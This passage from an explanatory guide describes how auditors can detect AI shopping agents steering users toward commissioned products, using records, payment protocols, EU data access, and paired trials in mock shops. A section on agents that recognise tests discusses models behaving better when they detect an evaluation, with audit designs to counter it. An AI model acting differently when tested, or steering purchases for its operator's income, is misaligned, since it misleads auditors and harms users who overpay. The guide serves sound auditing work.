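The $2 difference is a poor measure of steering. The rival may search better, or it may have incentives of its own. If both operators earn commissions from the same shops, steering might make both agents' users pay $3 more, and the auditor would see no difference between them. Rivals can share a bias even without shared income, for example because they learned from similar reviews or use the same product feed. ChatGPT and Gemini come from competing companies, yet both leaned towards established brands in Zac and Gal's research.

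Rival agents may disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with money. Amplifying's *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode agreed on only 47% of identical product queries. In one case, Google recommended a refurbished 2020 MacBook Air over the superior 2025 model in the same price range. Amplifying attributes this to merchants' stock and prices. An auditor who used Google as the baseline would have marked down a rival for choosing the better laptop.

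An auditor can learn more by comparing an agent with several rivals that have different sources of income than with just one. If agents funded by subscriptions pay about $49 for the kettle and those funded by commissions pay about $52, commissions become a more plausible explanation for the higher price. But the subscription agents may also use better models, so the auditor would still want to see what happens when a commission stops.

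### A random choice among acceptable options

The auditor can calculate this baseline from a list of offers that meet the user's request. If the shops charge $57 on average for the kettle, that is the expected cost of a random choice, and the agent paid $5 less. This is evidence of some skill, but it does not rule out steering, since an agent can do better than chance and still pass over the best offer to earn a commission.

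Chance is a much stronger baseline when the favoured products are also chosen at random. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) secretly labelled a random fifth of the books in a large catalogue as sponsored, then let people choose a book. The sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others, so people should have picked one about 20% of the time. They picked one 22.4% of the time with a search engine that promoted the books through placement, and 61.2% of the time with a chatbot that used persuasion. Quality cannot explain the excess here, though it might in a real shop, where sellers with good products may be more willing to pay for promotion.

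The travel site Expedia ran a larger experiment, with public data on 166,039 hotel searches from 2012 and 2013. It listed the hotels in random order in about 30% of the searches and used its own ranking in the rest. Ursu explains in *The Power of Rankings* (2018) that normal search records can't be used to isolate a ranking's effect, because people pay more attention to the top of the list and sites also put the most relevant products there. When the order is random, any advantage that hotels at the top have must come from their position.

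Martin (2021) used part of these data in *Identifying Consumer-Welfare Changes when Online Search Platforms Change Their Lists* to estimate that Expedia's ranking left users $8.11 better off on average than random order (95% confidence interval $6.11 to $9.74). Hiding the five most popular hotels would have cost them $23.87, so a platform can harm users more by omitting options than it helps them by sorting the list well. The random lists were not perfectly neutral because they kept some positions for sponsored hotels.

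Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, modelled how people scroll through the same lists and found a smaller benefit. These are his estimates of what three rankings would achieve compared with random order:

| Ranking | Gain per user who books | Change in Expedia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Expedia's own | $2.15 | +1.4% |
| Designed for consumers | $12.20 | +5.9% |
| Designed for revenue | $9.30 | +10.5% |

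Expedia probably ranked its hotels badly rather than steering customers toward higher commissions. Its ranking is about $10 worse for consumers than the one designed for them, which an auditor might take as a sign of steering, but it also earns far less than the ranking designed for revenue. If Expedia had sacrificed customers' interests for commissions, it should have earned more. This conclusion covers only commissions proportional to price, because the model leaves out sponsored positions. It also depends on the model, since earlier studies of the same data found a sharper conflict between revenue and consumers' interests. Greminger argues that those studies underestimated how much a hotel's position affects bookings.

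In Greminger's estimates, most of the benefit of the rankings came from finding a better hotel, and little came from saving search time. The average user would pay only 2 cents to see one more hotel, and among users who booked, no ranking saved more than 17 cents' worth of scrolling per person.

Hotels might also change their prices if a random order lasted. They have a reason to charge less when a high price pushes them down the list. In a simulation by Eisfeld, Expedia's ranking lowered prices by €1.89 on average compared with a random order. An auditor who assumed prices would stay the same would miss this benefit of the ranking.

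### The agent's earlier behaviour

An auditor with old records of an agent's purchases can check whether the agent's choices changed when its operator began earning money from them. For example, anyone who records ChatGPT Wallet's choices today will have a baseline if OpenAI starts taking a cut of purchases.

Prices change over time. Suppose the kettle agent paid $47 in spring, before its operator introduced commissions, and pays $52 now. The best offer rose from $46 to $48 over the same period, so $2 of the $5 increase is probably due to inflation or the season. The other $3 is the increase in regret, from $1 to $4.

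Commissions may not have caused that growth either. The operator may have released a new model in the same month, or a large shop may have started blocking the agent. Comparing the agent with a rival that lost access to the same shop but introduced no commissions would help separate the effect of commissions from that of the lost access. The auditor should also ask how the operator made money in spring. If shops were already paying it another way, the spring prices already include steering, and the increase since then understates the total effect of steering.

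### What advisers buy for themselves

Human advisers have the same knowledge whether they buy and sell for themselves or for a client, but they keep all of the gain when they act for themselves. If they get better results for themselves, incompetence is a poor explanation for why their clients do worse.

Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, applied this test to estate agents. They found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than other houses, after staying on the market 9.5 days longer. An agent gives up little by persuading a client to accept an early offer. If waiting would add 3.7% to the price of a $300,000 house, an agent who keeps 1.5% of the price would get only about $170 of the extra $11,100. The study controlled for observable features, but agents may own homes that are better in ways the records don't show. Some clients may also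 have been glad to take less money and move sooner.

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that financial advisers in Canada traded often, chased returns, preferred expensive funds and diversified too little, in their own accounts as well as their clients'. Their net returns were −3% a year, similar to those of their clients. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, so they were not doing it just for appearances. The data covered 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients, according to CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*.

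An auditor who used these advisers' own portfolios as the baseline would find almost no loss, even though clients were paying a lot for bad advice. The comparison provides useful evidence about motive, but it barely measures harm and doesn't rule out disloyalty. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier version of the research, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves, although differences in beliefs explained most of the variation in what advisers earned.

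A firm can also profit from sincere mistakes. If it relies on commissions, it gains by hiring people who believe in expensive funds, without asking them to mislead anyone. Similarly, the operator of an AI agent could test several versions of a model and keep the one that earns the most. That version might choose the same kettles with or without a commission, so removing the commission would not reveal the operator's motive.

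An AI agent has no house or pension of its own, so the closest equivalent is what it buys for its operator, such as kettles for the operator's offices. The auditor would need the operator's purchasing records and would have to subtract any commission the operator earned on those orders. At a 10% commission, a $52 kettle costs the operator $46.80, which is less than a $48 kettle from a shop that pays no commission. The operator could therefore buy the same kettle its agent buys for users and save $1.20, while the users overpay by $4.

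## Get records the operator cannot tailor to the audit

Those purchasing records and much of the other evidence an auditor needs belong to the operator. If the operator chooses which purchases to hand over, it could leave out kettles from the shops that pay it most. If it knows when the auditor will be shopping, it could suspend its commissions for that week. The auditor therefore has to decide what to collect about each transaction, then find sources that the operator can't edit or prepare for.

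### What to record

A full record has nine fields, and each missing field makes at least one test impossible:

| Field | What the auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| The user's request and later answers | Check the purchase against the request, or put bounds on regret |
| Options available | Measure regret, or find dominated choices |
| Options the agent saw, in order | Separate the agent's favouritism from the shop's |
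| Full price, with delivery, tax and fees | Compare prices for the same product |
| Times of request and payment | Match the purchase to the offers or share prices of that moment |
| Model version | Compare choices before and after a commission begins |
| What the agent proposed and what the user bought | Separate the agent's advice from the user's judgement |
| Returns, refunds and complaints | Run an outcome test, which compares how favoured and other choices turn out |
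| What each option paid the operator | Identify conflict cases |

The last field is usually the hardest to get.

These two records, with invented figures, cover a kettle and the $200 Ford order from earlier:

| | Kettle | Ford shares |
|---|---|---|
| Request and answers | This kettle, under $60; no hurry | $200 of Ford stock; no questions asked |
| Options available | $48, $51, $52 and $57, delivered | Best quoted price $12.50; market makers A and B |
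| Options seen | $52, then $57 | The $12.50 quote |
| Full price | $46 + $6 delivery = $52 | 16 shares × $12.50 = $200 |
| Times | Request 14:03, payment 14:06 | Request 10:02:11, execution 10:02:19 |
| Model version | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Proposed and bought | The $52 offer, both times | Immediate purchase, sent to A |
| Afterwards | No return within 30 days | No complaint |
| Paid to operator | $0, $0, $2.60 and $2.85 | 3 cents from A; B would pay 1 cent |

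The kettle buyer paid $4 more than necessary. But the agent chose the cheaper of the two offers it saw, even though the other would have earned the operator 25 cents more. The auditor should ask why the agent never saw the $48 and $51 offers, both from shops that pay no commission. The share record cannot show whether B would have given a better price, so researchers have placed identical orders through several brokers at once.

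### Receipts and payment authorisations

The operator has the least control over receipts. The shop issues them and the card network keeps its own record of the payment, so an operator that altered its copy would risk contradicting both. An ordinary receipt lists the product, the full price and the time, which is enough to compare prices if the auditor also recorded other shops' offers that day.

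Payment protocols for agents add evidence of what the user authorised. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, the shop cryptographically signs the contents of the basket so that any later change can be detected. A "checkout mandate" authorises the purchase and a "payment mandate" authorises the payment. If the user will be absent when the agent buys, they approve conditions in advance, such as a list of acceptable products and shops. The sample basket in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists a $199 pair of sneakers, the shop's name, the shipping terms and a 30-day return policy.

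A signature protects the contents of a record but doesn't show what the agent left out. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent works out what the user wants, by a process the protocol doesn't cover, and then drafts the mandates. If the agent lists only the $90 grinder as acceptable, the user's signature proves they agreed to it, but not that they knew about the $60 one. The checkout mandate and its receipt also have no fields for rejected offers, the model version or commissions.

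AP2 also does not specify how long companies must keep these records or how to retrieve them. Either the agent or the shop may be able to supply the checkout mandate, and an auditor should prefer the shop's copy. However, one company can play several or all of the roles in AP2. If the operator is also the shop, the shop's signature is hardly more independent than the operator's own logs.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) has similar strengths and gaps. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* requires shops to return the items, discounts, taxes, fees, shipping and totals, but not the alternatives the agent considered. OpenAI wrote it for purchases inside ChatGPT but has since retired Instant Checkout, so it shows what a record can contain, not what ChatGPT records today. According to Stripe, ACP also provides updates on delivery and refunds, which would help with outcome tests.

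*AI agent API integration with ACP*, which the payments company Adyen updated in August 2026, describes an optional field for affiliate schemes. These schemes pay a commission for referring a buyer. The field names the scheme, the publisher that made the referral and the campaign. The example gives no commission amount, so an auditor would have to find the rate elsewhere. The field is optional, so an empty one doesn't prove that nobody earned a commission.

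### Operator logs and donated data

Only the operator is likely to hold all nine fields. In *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025) conclude that a platform's support can make audits much more precise, but that auditors then have to trust the platform to cooperate in good faith.

An auditor can check the operator's logs against receipts from users, as long as the operator doesn't know who supplied the receipts. If the operator had deleted 5% of purchases from its logs, a random sample of 60 receipts would include at least one deleted purchase about 95% of the time.

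The operator may offer only summary statistics, with random noise added to protect privacy. In one example that Harpenau and colleagues cite, the noise roughly quadrupled the sample needed for an accurate audit. At that rate, the grinder audit would need about 1,600 runs on each side instead of 400.

Users can also donate their chats, or install a browser extension that records what they see, as volunteers did for a study of Amazon. Donated data come from real purchases, but the people who volunteer may differ from other users. In the earlier kettle example, half of all users were bargain hunters, who lost $3 each, while the rest saved $9 each. If bargain hunters made up 80% of volunteers, the donated data would show an average loss of 60 cents instead of a $3 saving. The auditor can correct for this by giving the other group more weight if they know how large each group is, but they can't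 correct for differences that nobody recorded.

Sales records also omit purchases that users abandoned. Suppose an agent proposes the $90 grinder to 60 of 100 users and the $60 grinder to the other 40. Half of the first group refuse and everyone in the second group accepts. The $90 grinder then accounts for 60% of proposals but only 43% of sales. An auditor who saw only receipts would underestimate the steering, because the users who noticed it bought nothing. ACP's status for cancelled checkouts would recover some of these cases, but not those where the user gave up before checkout.

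Logs that leave out rejected offers can hide the worst steering. If the operator's log contained only the $52 and $57 kettles, the agent would appear to have made the best possible choice. The auditor has to search the shops independently, at about the same time as the agent did, to detect the missing offers. Even complete logs may be split between companies. When Walmart's Sparky takes over a basket from Gemini, Google probably has the record of the search and Walmart the record of the purchase, so an auditor would need to link the two.

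### Access under EU law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act can compel some companies to share data with researchers. It covers only platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), qualifying researchers can get data that are already public on the service. "Vetted" researchers, who must also belong to a research institution, can apply for non-public data.

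The non-public data could fill several of the nine fields. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) gives examples of such data, including what individual users saw, the data behind recommendations, advertising prices and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a service to different users. If an operator had tested its agent with and without commissions, those results might be better evidence than anything an outsider could produce.

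Article 40 will soon apply to at least part of ChatGPT. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 and gave it until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the law might also cover its chat function as a "related system", but this is unsettled.

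A researcher could therefore probably request data on the products that ChatGPT's search shows to people in the EU. Article 40 does not cover purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, because it concerns risks in the EU and the wallet is so far available only in the US. It does not cover Robinhood's agents either, because the company has too few customers to be designated.

The research must also concern a "systemic risk", a category that includes harm to consumer protection. Widespread steering therefore seems to qualify, but one user's overpriced purchase would not. Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026), in *Seeing in the dark*, argue for a broad reading of the law, but *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes significant legal, technical and organisational barriers to using it.

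The national regulator has 80 working days, about four months, to approve an application or explain why it can't, and may take longer. It then publishes an overview of each approved request, and the company can ask for changes. An operator would therefore know about the audit in advance. It could improve its agent's future behaviour but couldn't change past purchases, so researchers should ask for data from before they applied. A company can seek to amend a request because it doesn't have the data, and an operator that never logged rejected offers would have a good case.

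### Payments hidden in the agent's tools

Even complete records from the operator and the shop may miss some payments. Agents get prices and product information through software tools, often using a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The tool's response goes into the model's input, so the tool's provider can add affiliate links or products it is paid to promote before the agent reaches any shop.

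In November 2026, *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues) measured how common ads are in the tools agents use. Of 101,363 openly accessible MCP endpoints (the addresses where agents connect to tools), 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of ads, and 226 of those returned ads when the researchers queried them. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers did not test another 159,724 endpoints that required credentials. The count also doesn't show how often agents use each tool, and one popular shopping tool could influence more purchases than hundreds of obscure ones.

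The ads were often hard to recognise. Only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of their links hid the destination, mostly behind a redirect on the tool provider's own site. EasyList, a list that browsers use to block ads, matched only 4.5% of the links. An auditor should therefore save the full response from every tool, including the links, and ask what both the operator and the tool provider earned.

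However, the ads do not prove steering. Many were affiliate links, which a provider may have added to results it would have returned anyway. The researchers also did not verify that anyone had paid for the ads.

The wording of a test query also affects which ads an auditor sees. Repeating the same query returned almost the same ads, with an overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the topic but changing the intent, for example by asking to buy a product online, lowered the overlap by 0.40. An auditor who asks general questions about coffee grinders may never see the ads that affect people buying one.

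### Agents that recognise a test

Auditors who use their own accounts can record every step and decide in advance what the imaginary user wants, which solves the problem of unknown preferences. Harpenau and colleagues warn that such accounts imitate real users imperfectly, may break a site's terms of service and risk being blocked. Auditors also cannot use this method at shops that keep agents off their own checkout, such as Amazon and, according to PYMNTS, the fashion company Tapestry.

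Test accounts may also get better treatment than real users. Sometimes a company arranges this deliberately, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during laboratory tests. But an AI model could also behave better in tests without anyone intending it. Developers often train models on artificial tasks and correct the bad behaviour they find, so a model may learn to behave well only in tasks that look like those. Current models sometimes recognise tests, and with some this shows in the reasoning they generate before acting. Outside auditors usually can't see that reasoning, and a model may recognise a test even when its reasoning doesn't mention it.

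A test can mislead even if neither the operator nor the model notices it. A new account has no purchase history, so it may not trigger the personalised offers that steer real users.

The effect could be large. Suppose an agent steers users in 30% of real conflict cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises two-thirds of the auditor's tests, the audit will find steering in only 10% of its tests.

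The first safeguard is to make the tests look like ordinary use. The auditor's accounts should have plausible histories and make routine purchases alongside the ones being audited. Requests should resemble those of real shoppers, including vague ones. A request with exactly two products and an obvious right answer is easy to recognise as a test, although it is easy to score.

The auditor should also keep the timing secret. An operator can agree to a year of testing without learning the dates or the accounts involved. Spreading the test purchases over the year makes it harder for the operator to behave well only when it expects a test.

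Finally, the auditor should compare test purchases with real ones. Suppose the agent chose the high-commission product in 10% of 200 test cases and 30% of 200 comparable cases from volunteers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 12 to 28 percentage points. Chance would be unlikely to explain the gap, but the volunteers might have asked for different things. The auditor can check this by repeating the volunteers' requests word for word from test accounts, soon after the originals. If the gap remains, the agent is probably responding to something about the accounts or the test, and the 10% would be a poor estimate of how often it chooses the high-commission product for real users.

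## Run paired trials in a mock shop

An auditor using a test account in a real shop controls the shopper but not the shop, which can change its prices, stock and ranking between purchases. In a mock shop, a working imitation of a shopping site, the auditor controls both. They can decide in advance which product is best for the user, then run the same purchase with and without commercial pressure.

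### Build a shop with a right answer

The auditor writes the request and the catalogue together so that, as in CAVEAT, exactly one product meets every requirement and is best on every stated preference. The other products should include near misses. If the request is for the quietest and lightest coffee grinder under $100, the catalogue could include a quieter grinder and a lighter one that each cost $120. Li and colleagues included products like these, so an agent that sorts by one feature and buys the top result gets the wrong product.

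The shop needs to generate every page from a record of each product's price, features and stock. The auditor can then change how the shop presents a grinder without changing the grinder's record. A program can check that only one product fits the request, that it is in stock, that a search can reach it and that the final price appears before payment. The auditor can tell from the order whether the agent succeeded, without judging the agent's reasoning.

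The auditor then makes two versions of the shop. In the matched control, the order of the results doesn't depend on which product is best, and the shop promotes nothing. In the other version, the shop favours certain products by ranking them higher, labelling them or revealing some costs late. The request, catalogue, prices and right answer stay the same. If R is the share of runs in which the agent buys the best product, then:

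effect of pressure = R(control) − R(pressure)

If an agent buys the best grinder in 80 of 100 control runs and 50 of 100 runs under pressure, the effect of the pressure is 30 percentage points. If an agent buys it in 5 of 100 runs in both versions, the effect is zero, but only because the agent rarely picks the best grinder even without pressure. The auditor should therefore report both rates as well as the difference.

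### Nine marketplaces under pressure

CAVEAT's nine marketplaces sell lodging, general goods, restaurant meals, groceries, second-hand items, sneakers, freelance services, crafts and sports gear. Its 52 standard tasks have about 70 products each. Li and colleagues ran every task three times with each of five models, which gave 780 runs in each version. Under pressure, the rate of best purchases fell by 61.3 points, from 78.6% to 17.3%. Every model did worse, by between 37.2 and 78.9 points. GPT-5.6 Sol fell least, from 91.0% to 53.8%, even though the researchers had set it to reason only briefly.

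Most of the failed purchases went to the products the shop was promoting. Each task had six promoted products, and agents bought one of them in 1.3% of control runs and 62.8% of runs under pressure. If the pressure had only confused the agents, their mistakes would have been spread across more products. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, never bought the best product under pressure, but it bought a promoted one in only 13.3% of runs, so something other than steering probably explains most of its failures.

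The researchers also switched on each form of pressure alone, using Sol on 20 general retail tasks:

| Pressure | What the shop does | Best purchases in 60 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Promotes nothing | 60 |
| Sponsored placement | Puts promoted products near the top, with a label | 38 |
| Preferential ranking | Lists favoured products first and pushes others down | 45 |
| Drip pricing | Shows the full price only on the product page | 50 |
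| Defaults and bundling | Preselects add-ons or upgrades | 54 |
| Promotional framing | Adds discount badges and reference prices | 56 |
| Friction | Adds steps to reach other products or undo a default | 57 |
| Trust signals | Adds badges and displays reviews more prominently | 58 |
| Scarcity and social proof | Shows low-stock and popularity messages | 59 |
| All eight | Combines them | 31 |

The two mechanisms that determine what an agent sees first reduced best purchases the most. Li and colleagues conclude that every mechanism reduces best purchases on its own, but the last four reduced them by only one to four in 60, which could be due to chance.

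The effects also overlap. If the eight mechanisms had acted independently, Sol would have bought the best product in about 18 of 60 runs with all of them on, but it did so in 31. Either placement or ranking alone will mislead an agent that takes the first acceptable product, so adding the second does little extra harm. An auditor with a small budget could therefore start with sponsored placement.

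Placement affects purchases beyond getting a product noticed. In the test that moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot, agents looked at it in 15 more runs and bought it in 48 more. Even if all 15 extra runs had ended in a purchase, the other 33 extra purchases would have come from runs where the agent might have looked at the product anyway.

More reasoning helped considerably on the retail tasks. Under full pressure, Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs at its low reasoning setting and 90.0% at its high one. The older GPT-5.5 rose from 11.7% to 50.0% at the medium setting, then stopped improving. But in the catalogue of 2,112 products, Sol failed every run under pressure even at its high setting. An audit in a small mock shop could clear an agent that would fail in a real one, where a search may return thousands of results.

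### Choose the favoured products at random

Li and colleagues chose the favoured products at random from those that were not the best. As in the experiment with randomly sponsored books, quality can't explain why purchases of them rose so sharply.

The random choice makes the test cleaner but less typical of real purchases. The favoured set never includes the best product, so every task involves a conflict, while only some real purchases do. If a quarter of purchases involved a conflict and pressure had no effect on the rest, the 61-point fall would average out to about 15 points across all purchases. Pressure might even help in some purchases without a conflict, by putting the best product where the agent sees it first.

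Products chosen at random are also likely to be poor. On a scale where the best product scores 1, the failed purchases under pressure averaged about 0.11. If real sponsored products are better, a sponsored purchase would usually harm the user less than CAVEAT suggests.

Li and colleagues describe the combination of all eight mechanisms as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents fail in real shops. But they left out fake reviews and false discounts, so some real shops may apply kinds of pressure that the test does not cover.

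### Randomise position, price and labels

CAVEAT shows whether pressure changes purchases, but not how much a label affects them compared with other factors, such as a lower price. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* with a simulator called ACES, whose mock shop displays eight products in two rows of four. The researchers took real Amazon listings in eight categories, including staplers and washing machines, and generated 500 random versions of each page. They shuffled the products, changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. The agent saw a screenshot of the page and had to choose one product for a typical person.

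No product was the right answer here, so the researchers could not count mistakes. They instead fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of how people choose among several options. It gives every product a score:

score = position + labels + a·ln(price) + b·rating + c·ln(reviews) + product's own appeal

The probability that the agent chooses product *j* is then:

P(j) = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all eight products

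The fitting procedure finds the values that make the agent's actual choices most probable. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the product's odds by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time has odds of 0.11. The label raises them to 0.32, a probability of 24%. The researchers assigned labels at random, so better products were no more likely to have one, and the increase from 10% to 24% is due to the label itself.

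The table shows how four changes would affect such a product. The last row follows from the researchers' position estimates.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from bottom row to top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

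All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 leaned towards the first column, Claude towards the middle two and Gemini towards the last two. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Position also mattered when they received a plain text list instead of a page, so the cause is not just how they read screenshots. An auditor who always put the favoured grinder in the top left corner would overestimate its appeal to GPT-4.1 and might underestimate its appeal to Claude.

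ACES found only a small penalty for a "Sponsored" label, while in CAVEAT sponsored placement did more harm than anything else. This difference may arise because CAVEAT's sponsored products had both a label and a position near the top, whereas ACES varied the two separately. Together, the results suggest that sponsors gain from the position and lose a little from the label, so a shop that dropped the label but kept the placement might steer agents slightly more.

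### Repeat the trials after each update

These estimates come from models that are more than a year old. A later poster, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues), adds Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and reports effects in the same directions, though models still differed in which positions they favoured.

An update can change what an agent buys even when the shop stays the same. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top, and its choices among products shifted substantially. A shop that already had its own brand in the top row would have gained sales without changing anything. An auditor who suspected a new commission could find the real cause by running both versions in the same mock shop.

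Newer models make fewer simple mistakes. In one ACES test, the listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one more than 63% of the time, and GPT-4o more than 25%. GPT-4.1 still failed to choose a slightly cheaper listing about 9% of the time. No label or promotion favoured the more expensive listings these agents chose.

Sellers can also adapt their product descriptions to the agent. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share of Gemini's choices by 23.6 percentage points. The auditor should keep descriptions the same in both versions of the shop, unless they want to test the wording.

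### Compare agents with people

An agent that responds to a badge may still be no worse than the person it shops for. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 30 people and 17 models from several companies on the same kind of choice. Their software, ABxLab, intercepts web pages and changes them before the agent receives them. An auditor can therefore run tests on an existing site instead of building a shop, though a live site's stock and prices may still change.

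The MIT-led team gave each agent two products from the same category, with similar ratings and prices no more than 50% apart. For each of 50 pairs, the team ran a version with no added message, one with a message on the first product and one with the same message on the second. The ten messages included "This product is a best seller!" and a warning that the product couldn't be returned. In further trials, the team gave both products the same rating, and then the same price as well.

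People were moderately sensitive to all of these changes. Showing a product first changed how often they chose it by 4 percentage points, a higher rating by 5, a lower price by 9.4 and a message by 9.9. The largest effect on agents was more than 90 points.

The gap does not prove that people chose better. An agent that nearly always buys the cheaper of two equally rated products is behaving sensibly if the user has said nothing about price. The human participants were in an online study and may have cared less about price than they would when spending their own money. People also differ from one another, so a badge that sways some may have no effect on others. Runs of one model are more alike, so a slight preference can determine the choice in nearly all of them.

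The position and message effects are harder to defend, especially when the products match on rating and price. But the requests in the main trials were vague, and clearer ones can make an agent less susceptible. On the project's website, Cherep and colleagues report that agents treated preferences such as a tight budget almost like strict rules. In ACES, telling agents to prioritise price reduced the advantage of an "Overall Pick" label, but some of the position effect remained. An audit that used only vague requests would probably overstate how much badges sway an agent whose user asks for the cheapest adequate kettle.

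### Put a price on the pressure

A large shift in an agent's choices may cost the user very little. If two pairs of headphones are identical and cost the same, the user loses nothing when the agent picks one because of its badge. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, therefore raised the price of the promoted product until agents chose it only half the time. The extra price measures how strongly the promotion influences the agents' choices.

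Agents chose between two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with the same rating and specifications, one of which had an added sentence such as "Only a few left in stock." At equal prices, the product with the added sentence won at least 95% of choices in six of the tested conditions, so their effects looked almost the same. But the price premium at which that product stopped winning most choices ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% across the six conditions. For $100 headphones, that would be $1.60 to $21.40.

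The conditional logit in ACES can produce similar figures without raising the price step by step. It implies that a seller with an "Overall Pick" label could charge Claude Sonnet 4 about 92% more and still be chosen as often, or about $115 for a $60 grinder. But the random price changes in ACES were deliberately modest, so this estimate probably extrapolates well beyond the prices the agent saw. Buecheler and colleagues tested premiums directly, and by the time the premium reached 26%, nearly all of their sentences had stopped winning a majority of choices. The two studies used different models and labels, and a shop's endorsement may well be worth more than a seller's sentence. An auditor who needs a dollar figure should still test the higher price rather than rely on a formula.

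Position can also distort this test. Suppose an agent always picks the first product. If the promoted product comes first in half the trials, the agent will choose it half the time and appear indifferent. Swapping the order removes this bias from the average but also conceals it, so the auditor should report the results for each position as well.

### A weak agent or a disloyal one

If an agent makes the best purchase less often in these trials, it is susceptible to the shop's pressure, which is a failure of care. The trials don't test whether the agent's operator is disloyal, because no operator earns anything from the agent's choices. To test loyalty, the auditor would keep the shop fixed and change the operator's instructions or income.

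An unintended weakness in an agent is harder to distinguish from deliberate steering when the shop also operates the agent. If Amazon's own agent tends to buy whatever Amazon's search puts first, Amazon earns more from that tendency. Trials in a mock shop can measure the tendency but can't show whether Amazon intended it.

Evidence that the problem can be fixed would make the operator's position harder to defend. Li and colleagues gave a mid-sized model, GPT-5.6 Terra, a procedure that recorded the user's stated preferences before browsing and let the model check, before buying, whether it had searched enough. Under pressure, the model made the best purchase 66.7% of the time with the procedure, up from 11.7%. Putting similar advice in the model's instructions raised the rate only to 30.0%, although the runs were nearly as long as with the full procedure. The full procedure took 2.6 times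 as long as an ordinary run, so an operator that declined to use it might be saving on computing costs, protecting its income from sponsors, or both.

### Draw tasks from real purchases

For CAVEAT, two researchers compared each mock marketplace with the site it imitated, and the team fixed the differences they found. The marketplaces also had robot checks, which about 1% of runs triggered. But most of the agents were models connected to an open-source browsing tool, not products such as ChatGPT Wallet. An operator may add its own search, instructions and checks, any of which could make its agent more or less robust than the model alone. The auditor should therefore test the finished product in the mock shop where possible.

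CAVEAT uses invented brand names so that the model has to judge each product from the page instead of from what it learned in training, but the model may infer from a catalogue full of unknown brands that it is being tested. ACES keeps the real listings and uses a choice model to estimate each product's own appeal, including that of its brand. An auditor could use both kinds of catalogue and compare the effects.

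The requests should come from real shoppers. A language model playing the shopper is cheaper but unreliable. Buecheler and colleagues cite a benchmark built from 31,865 real online shopping sessions, on which the best model using prompts alone predicted the user's next action only 11.86% of the time. The models also tended to buy more often than the real users did. A mock shop in which every task ends with a purchase is also biased toward buying, so some tasks should have no acceptable product, and the right answer should be to buy nothing.

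An auditor with purchase records from volunteers could build the tasks from a random sample of those records. For each record, the auditor would copy the request word for word and rebuild the catalogue from the offers available that day, in the order the shop showed them. Most of these requests won't have a single best product, so the auditor could ask the volunteers to choose from the full list, without labels and in random order, and treat their choices as the right answers. If a volunteer can't decide between two products, either should count.

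The sample would also show how often conflicts arise, which CAVEAT's design cannot show. Suppose the shop promoted something worse than the volunteer's choice in 60 of 200 purchases. The auditor could run the agent on all 200, with and without the promotion, and report the effect in those 60 separately from the other 140. The result for the 60 would measure how strongly a promotion sways the agent when the promoted product is worse, and the result for all 200 would be closer to what the shop's users experience.

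## Switch the operator's incentive on and off

An operator can tell an agent about its commercial partners in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. To test whether commissions influence the agent, the auditor runs the same task with and without a sentence about them in the system prompt, and changes nothing else.

*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a trial in which twelve AI models answered 33 clinical cases written by physicians, with and without a clearly labelled drug ad. The models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the ad and 35% without it, a difference of about 13 percentage points. An auditor who had seen only the responses with the ad might have attributed the full 47.6% to it.

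### Change which product is sponsored

The auditor can also leave the commercial sentence in place and change the product it names. Suppose an agent chooses between grinders X and Y, with 100 runs of each version:

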